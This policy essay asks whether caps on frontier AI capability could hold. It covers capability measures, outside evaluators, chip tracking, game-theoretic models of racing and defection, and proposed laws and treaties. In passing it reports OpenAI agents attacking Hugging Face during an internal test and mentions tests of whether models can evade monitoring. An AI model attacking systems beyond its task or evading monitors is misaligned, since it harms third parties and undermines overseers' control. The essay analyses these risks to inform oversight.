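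Many supporters of a cap worry most that AI will improve itself faster than people can supervise it. A limit based on how much AI contributes to AI research could target this directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

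These measures could reveal a danger that other scores miss, because a model with an unremarkable test score might still be very useful inside a lab. But the results depend heavily on definitions, so a company could choose whichever figure suited it. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that in early 2026 AI was making engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast. If engineering took half of a project's time and the rest did not speed up, the whole project would be only 1.23 times as fast.

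Measuring the effect also requires estimating how long the work would have taken without AI, which becomes harder as employees stop doing such work by hand. This measure is the hardest of those discussed here for an outsider to check, because almost all the evidence is in a company's internal records.

Kaplan proposed keeping loss as an early warning and adding capability scores taken after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of AI's role in research. This combination would make cheating harder, since a trick that raises loss would not lower the other scores. But it would also be harder to turn into a clear limit, because companies would have to agree on what to do when the measures conflicted.

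### Who could check

Customers cannot measure a commercial model's pretraining loss, because they get only the fully trained version. Ivanov could test open-weight models because anyone can download them. To measure it for Claude or GPT, an outside evaluator would need access to the model from before reinforcement learning.

An evaluator with that access could run the model on secret text and inspect the training code and data for tricks. Larsen and colleagues also suggest training the model briefly to bring out abilities the company may have hidden. If the model's loss quickly fell below the limit, the original score was probably misleading.

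The evaluator must also know which models exist. Otherwise a company could choose which models to submit, as Phoebus factories could choose which bulbs to submit. The evaluator would need records of every large training run and would need to compare them with the company's use of chips.

Anthropic plans to take its embedded evaluators from several organisations, and 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has also committed to having embedded evaluators. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei on why published reports are not enough: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators could also protect trade secrets by telling rivals only whether a company had stayed within the limit. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures had given competitors a clearer picture of its position.

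A check on released products would miss any stronger models a company uses internally. Anthropic recently disclosed that its best model on sale, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on its index, while a model it was using internally in November scored 186.3. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic chose to reveal this, and a voluntary arrangement would not force a less open company to do the same.

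Tracking advanced chips could help find companies that had not agreed to any inspection. Governments or manufacturers would record where the chips went, and inspectors could look for places with enough of them to train a frontier model. But these records would not show whether anyone had trained one. A large lab could hide a forbidden training run by using some of the many chips it has for serving customers.

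More efficient training makes tracking harder. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and does useful work 40 per cent of the time. A company would need about 32,000 such chips to complete 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If more efficient training cut the requirement to 10²⁵ operations, the company would need about 3,200 chips, which are much easier to hide. backslashN worries that such efficiency gains undermine proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters.

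### Limits on training and limits on release

A company can comply with a limit on the models it releases while training whatever it likes. Outsiders can check such a limit fairly easily by buying the product and testing it. The limit would reduce the danger from criminals using the model, but would do little about the danger from models inside the company. It would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because the attack happened during an internal test. A company could also keep using its best unreleased model to speed up its research.

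A limit on training deals with these dangers earlier, but it needs a measure that works before the model is finished. A company can calculate compute in advance and forecast or measure loss during pretraining. It can measure overall capability only after training a model, when the model may already be over the limit. The company could still use a capability index to decide whether to stop using that model or delay the next one.

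Neither kind of limit stops companies from preparing to go further. Under a limit on release, they can build stronger models and keep them for later sale. Under a limit on training, they can keep discovering better methods without using them. Larsen and colleagues warn that this would allow rapid progress if the limit ended or someone stole the methods. They still favour a loss limit, but would also restrict research into better pretraining.

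In his 30 November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The delay was not part of a shared limit. Lotz (2026) reported it the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Amodei has also suggested a cooling-off period between training and release, in which a company would wait several days before using a new model for AI research so that evaluators could test it first. They could check compliance from the company's records of when its researchers began using the model, without agreeing on a measure of intelligence.

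## Whether a cap on frontier AI would hold

Frontier AI shares some features that sustained earlier caps, such as a small number of leading firms and a government that might act if they do not. But a lab that broke a cap might gain a lead its rivals could never close, and labs outside the cap would be close behind those inside it.

Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 and want to regulate AI, but a professor of public affairs expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules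 as Democrats eye oversight*).

| Condition | An earlier case | Frontier AI in December 2026 | Effect on a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of able firms | Japan's carmakers association had 14 members | Five American developers signed the White House accord | Helps |
| Detection lag | Anyone could read a train timetable | Anthropic's best internal model scored 6.9 points above its best on sale | Hurts |
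| Gain from defecting | Small for kei cars, large in motor racing | AI help nearly doubles the pace of improvement at Anthropic | Hurts |
| Outsiders | Porsche exploited the 250 km/h limit | Chinese labs are usually within 6 to 12 months | Hurts |
| Regulatory threat | The Coast Guard could impose a rule on jet skis | Congress may pass a law, and Trump may veto it | Helps a little |
| Customer pressure | Gun owners boycotted Smith & Wesson | Some subscribers are suing over an alleged slowdown, while many voters are unhappy about AI | Mixed |
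| Legal cover | A lawsuit ended the television code | No exemption from competition law | Hurts |

Investors may matter as much as customers. Axios estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, so a long slowdown could be expensive even for people who have never used a chatbot, though a short one may not be. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day the company announced that it would delay its next training run, although share prices move for many reasons.

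### A lead that rivals cannot take back

Suppose a lab secretly trains a model above the limit and uses it for AI research. When its rivals find out, they can race too, but they start with weaker models and so do slower research.

Let k be the share of its temporary advantage that the defector keeps for good. After its rivals respond, it earns R = P + k(D − P) per period. The condition for a cap that enforces itself then becomes

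**d^L × (1 − k) ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).**

Since d^L is always below 1, no firm is patient enough to keep the cap once 1 − k falls to the fraction on the right, which happens when k reaches (C − P)/(D − P). In the starting case (D = 15, C = 10, P = 6), this is 4/9, or about 44 per cent. A defector that keeps that much earns 10 per period even after its rivals retaliate fully, the same as it earned under the cap.

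| Share of the advantage kept | d^L must be at least | Longest lag that still deters at d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.556 | 5 periods |
| 20% | 0.694 | 3 periods |
| 30% | 0.794 | 2 periods |
| 40% | 0.926 | None, though one period would work at d = 0.95 |
| 45% | 1.010 | None at any discount factor |

The share kept probably also grows with the delay. If it grows by 10 percentage points for each period without detection, rivals must respond within two periods instead of five.

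*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the same problem in a model of two AI firms. A racing firm advances at speed 1, while a firm that keeps pace with safety research advances at a slower speed, g. A firm that races unseen for L periods gets ahead by L × (1 − g). Its rival can then speed up to 1 but no further, so the gap never closes.

A fine could remove the gain from defecting, but only if it can be enforced. If R is 11, d is 0.9 and rivals respond after one period, defecting is worth 114 and keeping the cap is worth 100, so a fine of about 15.6 on discovery would cancel the difference. Phoebus members had a reason to pay their fines, because refusing would have brought back open competition. The defector in this example would prefer open competition to the cap, so it would pay only if a court or government forced it to.

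Nobody knows how long a lead in automated research would last. The leading American labs are still only months apart after years of racing, which suggests that earlier leads faded as staff changed jobs and rivals copied ideas. But people did most of the research behind those leads. If a lab's models do the research instead, having a better model may be the main reason the lab stays ahead.

### A race with no cap

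*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how much safety AI developers would give up to win a race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

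A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that number exceeds 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take every precaution, while five choose a safety level of 0.4. The formulas for all three cases give these chances of disaster:

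| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make an AI race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot for winning. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

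Information is dangerous because it lets the leader see how close the runner-up is. When everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Halving e cuts the risk for five fully informed teams from 67 to 45 per cent.

In this model, teams race once and cannot make an agreement or respond to cheating. Under a cap, firms that can see a breach can respond to it, and Fudenberg and Koh find that revealing progress before release makes restraint easier to sustain. Both results can be right, because labs may use published capabilities to judge how hard they must race when there is no cap, and can use the same figures to detect cheating when there is one. Evaluators who told rivals only whether a lab had kept to the cap would provide most of the help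 in detecting cheating while revealing less about how hard rivals must race.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to model a race between labs that choose how much computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts in every field.

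| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75 per cent is an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the differences between rows are more informative than the absolute values. Even the differences depend on Gan's assumption that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research.

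In Gan's model of three labs, each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds but keeps all the commercial benefit. A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes about 33 times as much danger as the labs would require if they decided together. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go at the pace they would choose together would not hold. However, each lab in the model chooses one level of research and sticks to it, so it cannot threaten to speed up if a rival does.

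Gan also finds that the permanent lead would disappear if every lab published its capability research immediately, because none could get ahead and all would slow to the common pace. In practice, labs would publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals could also read what they published.

### When shared danger deters a defector

An AI lab that exceeds a cap might destroy itself and its competitors, a risk that a carmaker selling a 300 km/h saloon did not face. That risk can keep labs within a cap they would otherwise break to gain a permanent lead.

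If exceeding the cap also brings a 2 per cent chance per period of a disaster that ends everyone's profits, defecting can become worth less than keeping the cap. For the defector that earns 11 per period forever once its rivals respond, the value of defecting falls from 114 to about 97, compared with 100 from keeping the cap. Above a break-even risk of roughly 1.6 per cent per period, a purely selfish firm would keep to the cap, provided that it believed in the risk and expected the cap to remove it.

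Fudenberg and Koh work this out for firms that can change speed at any time. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. They summarise the danger of racing as a single constant rate:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain restraint.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, they may settle into either restraint or a race.
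- Above (1 − g)α, endless racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival does not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. They fall to 0.1 and 0.2 if safety research speeds up to g = 0.9. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, partly because a firm gives up less growth by waiting for it.

In the middle range, restraint survives only if firms detect cheating soon enough, though fear of the danger can partly make up for slow detection. With the same α, β and g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant danger above the safety line, raising that danger from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable detection delay about seven times as long.

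*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model, players race however large the catastrophe would be, because the shared danger cancels out of their decisions. That makes sense for a lab that expects someone else to build the dangerous system anyway. Elon Musk has given this reason for taking part in the race, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

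The disagreement is over whether one lab's restraint makes anyone safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down keeps everyone safe until its rival catches up, which would not take long if several rivals are only months behind. Labs also have to agree on the size of the risk, because the lab with the lowest estimate has the most reason to break the cap. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

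### Outsiders and Moonshot's restraint

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

Developers outside the cap therefore limit how long a cap among American labs can usefully last. In Gan's calculation, a common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent if there is no limit on how long it can delay progress, but only to 47 per cent if the delay can be at most 12 months.

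Some outsiders might slow down when the leaders do, because they learn from the leaders' models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the American government's science adviser, accused the Chinese lab Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation. If the accusation is true, part of Moonshot's progress depends on Anthropic releasing better models. Moonshot could still do its own research during a pause.

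Kimi K3 was well behind the strongest comparison models in hacking. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes government tests in which Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice in any of 41 tasks involving a component of the Chrome browser, while the strongest models succeeded in 20 on average. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot released its weights, so anyone can download and run it.

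Moonshot was more careful with the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous version had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) calls the company's account of measuring and reducing the skill unusually frank for a product launch.

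Moonshot did this without joining a pact. It probably lost little business, since most customers want help with programming rather than with breaking into computers. Moonshot also promised to publish the weights by 4 November, and a skilled user could then train the model further to restore some of what the company removed. Still, an outsider voluntarily made its product worse at something dangerous, which Porsche never did. Chinese labs may be willing to accept limits on particular skills that frighten their own government and customers. They would give up much more by accepting a limit on general capability, because they need it to catch up.

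### How much the old cases can tell us

The best argument against the comparison is that the old caps required companies to give up very little. The jet ski limit withheld a few miles an hour, and hardly anyone could use the speed that German carmakers gave up. An AI cap would withhold the main thing customers pay for. The advantage gained by breaking it might also be permanent, whereas a faster car gave its maker an advantage only until the next one appeared.

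The surviving cases are also a biased sample. Suppose that industries adopt 50 caps that require little sacrifice, of which 60 per cent last, and 50 that require a large one, of which 5 per cent last. About 92 per cent of the surviving caps would be ones that required little sacrifice. Someone who studied only the survivors could conclude that voluntary caps usually work, and greatly overestimate the chance that a cap requiring a large sacrifice would last. Agreements that collapsed during negotiations would not appear in the sample.

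*Paths Untaken* (Matthijs Maas, 2022) argues that technological restraint is probably more common in history than people think, partly because a technology that nobody built leaves few traces. *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) lists examples, including human cloning, geoengineering and recombinant DNA, on which scientists organised a temporary moratorium in the 1970s. Governments, funders and public disapproval helped hold back many of these technologies, so they are better evidence that societies can slow a technology down than that competing firms can do so on their own.

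Grace also questioned whether AI is an ordinary arms race. If the winner dies along with everyone else, a developer that understands this has no reason to race, even if a rival is racing. In the terms used here, D is then lower than C, so there is no temptation to defect. Developers who think they can win safely will not accept that description. Amodei, for one, writes that he believes "it is possible to build AI safely".

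In other respects, the comparison is more encouraging. The five leading American developers are few enough to watch one another. Many of their employees fear the same outcome, as the July statement showed, while American carmakers mostly feared Congress. The regulatory threat is more concrete than anything BMW faced in 1987, because officials have already delayed AI releases. This threat makes an open race less attractive, but not to a developer that breaks the cap expecting to be too far ahead for a later law to matter, or to a lab in another country.

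An unsupported cap on overall capability would therefore probably fail, either because an outsider caught up or because a member feared that another was secretly ahead. A short delay or a limit on one dangerous skill has a better chance of holding because a member gains less by breaking it. Anthropic's waiting period before it uses a new model for AI research is one such delay. If the new model would speed up research by 20 per cent, a 14-day wait means losing about three days of progress.

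### Three ways to turn a pledge into a rule

Amodei does not think voluntary restraint is enough. Stanton quotes his warning that "the defection of one company" would endanger the public even if most frontier companies were completely safe.

His November essay proposes an American law with five elements. Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release, internal use or further training. Outside evaluators would work inside each company. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable new model for AI research. Finally, the law would pace the whole industry. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that it would stop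 companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

These powers address the permanent lead better than a pact could. Evaluators would detect violations sooner, and a government that can stop a lab from using its forbidden model can punish the lab and also take away its lead. A law might also make the waiting period longer and harder to abandon. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone, but Anthropic has bound itself to only 14, and Parekh notes that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

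The law would not bind Chinese labs. Amodei wants to slow them with tighter controls on chips, remote access to data centres and distillation. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. Mowshowitz supports both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), but he doubts that careful management can make superintelligence safe and considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

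Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on the same day. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes America and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

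The Compact could cover outsiders that an American law would not, and its broad principles should be easier to accept than a numerical limit. But checks alone may not slow the labs down. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent also makes the labs race harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to about 54 per cent. Gan makes the same criticism of the White House accord, which audits safety but does not limit speed.

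The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. A coalition led by America and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to enforce. Inspectors would locate AI chips and check how people used them. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, and the coalition could disrupt forbidden projects.

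| | Amodei's law | Manchester Compact | Treaty draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Capability thresholds tied to safeguards | Principles, with details to negotiate | 10²⁴ operations, plus a ban on some research |
| Who is covered | American frontier labs | Countries that join | Eventually every country |
| Enforcement | Government can block training and release | To negotiate | Inspections, sanctions and disruption |
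| Main obstacle | A presidential veto | Agreement between rival governments | Lack of political will |

Only the treaty draft tries to deal with both outsiders and secret research, and it would be the hardest to police. Its training limit is a hundred times lower than the threshold in California's SB 53. A company could reach the limit in 90 days with about 320 of the chips in the earlier example, so inspectors would have to find small clusters as well as giant data centres. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready to sign the treaty and that it would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, but they think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify those losses.

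America and China have taken a much smaller step together. Amodei welcomed White House moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not cap AI performance, but governments that had used one to report incidents might find it easier to trust each other's reports under a treaty.

### Would rules protect the leaders?

Binding rules could also help the companies that ask for them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to complete a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. If certification cost $20 million, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2 per cent of it on certification, while one with $50 million would spend 40 per cent.

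Supporters reply that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would never pay for certification. A cap on capability also holds back the leaders first. These points answer the objection for firms that want to stay small, but they are less reassuring for a firm that wants to overtake Anthropic, which would have to pay for certification just as it became a serious competitor.

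How much the rules entrench the leading companies would depend on who runs them. According to Axios, Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, and Altman wants an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis prefers a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the government, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. His version could start soonest, because it would begin with voluntary reviews. It would also give the leading companies the most influence over their challengers, the kind of influence steel conduit makers had when they packed a vote on plastic conduit. Setting fees in proportion to revenue and giving independent members a majority would reduce that danger.
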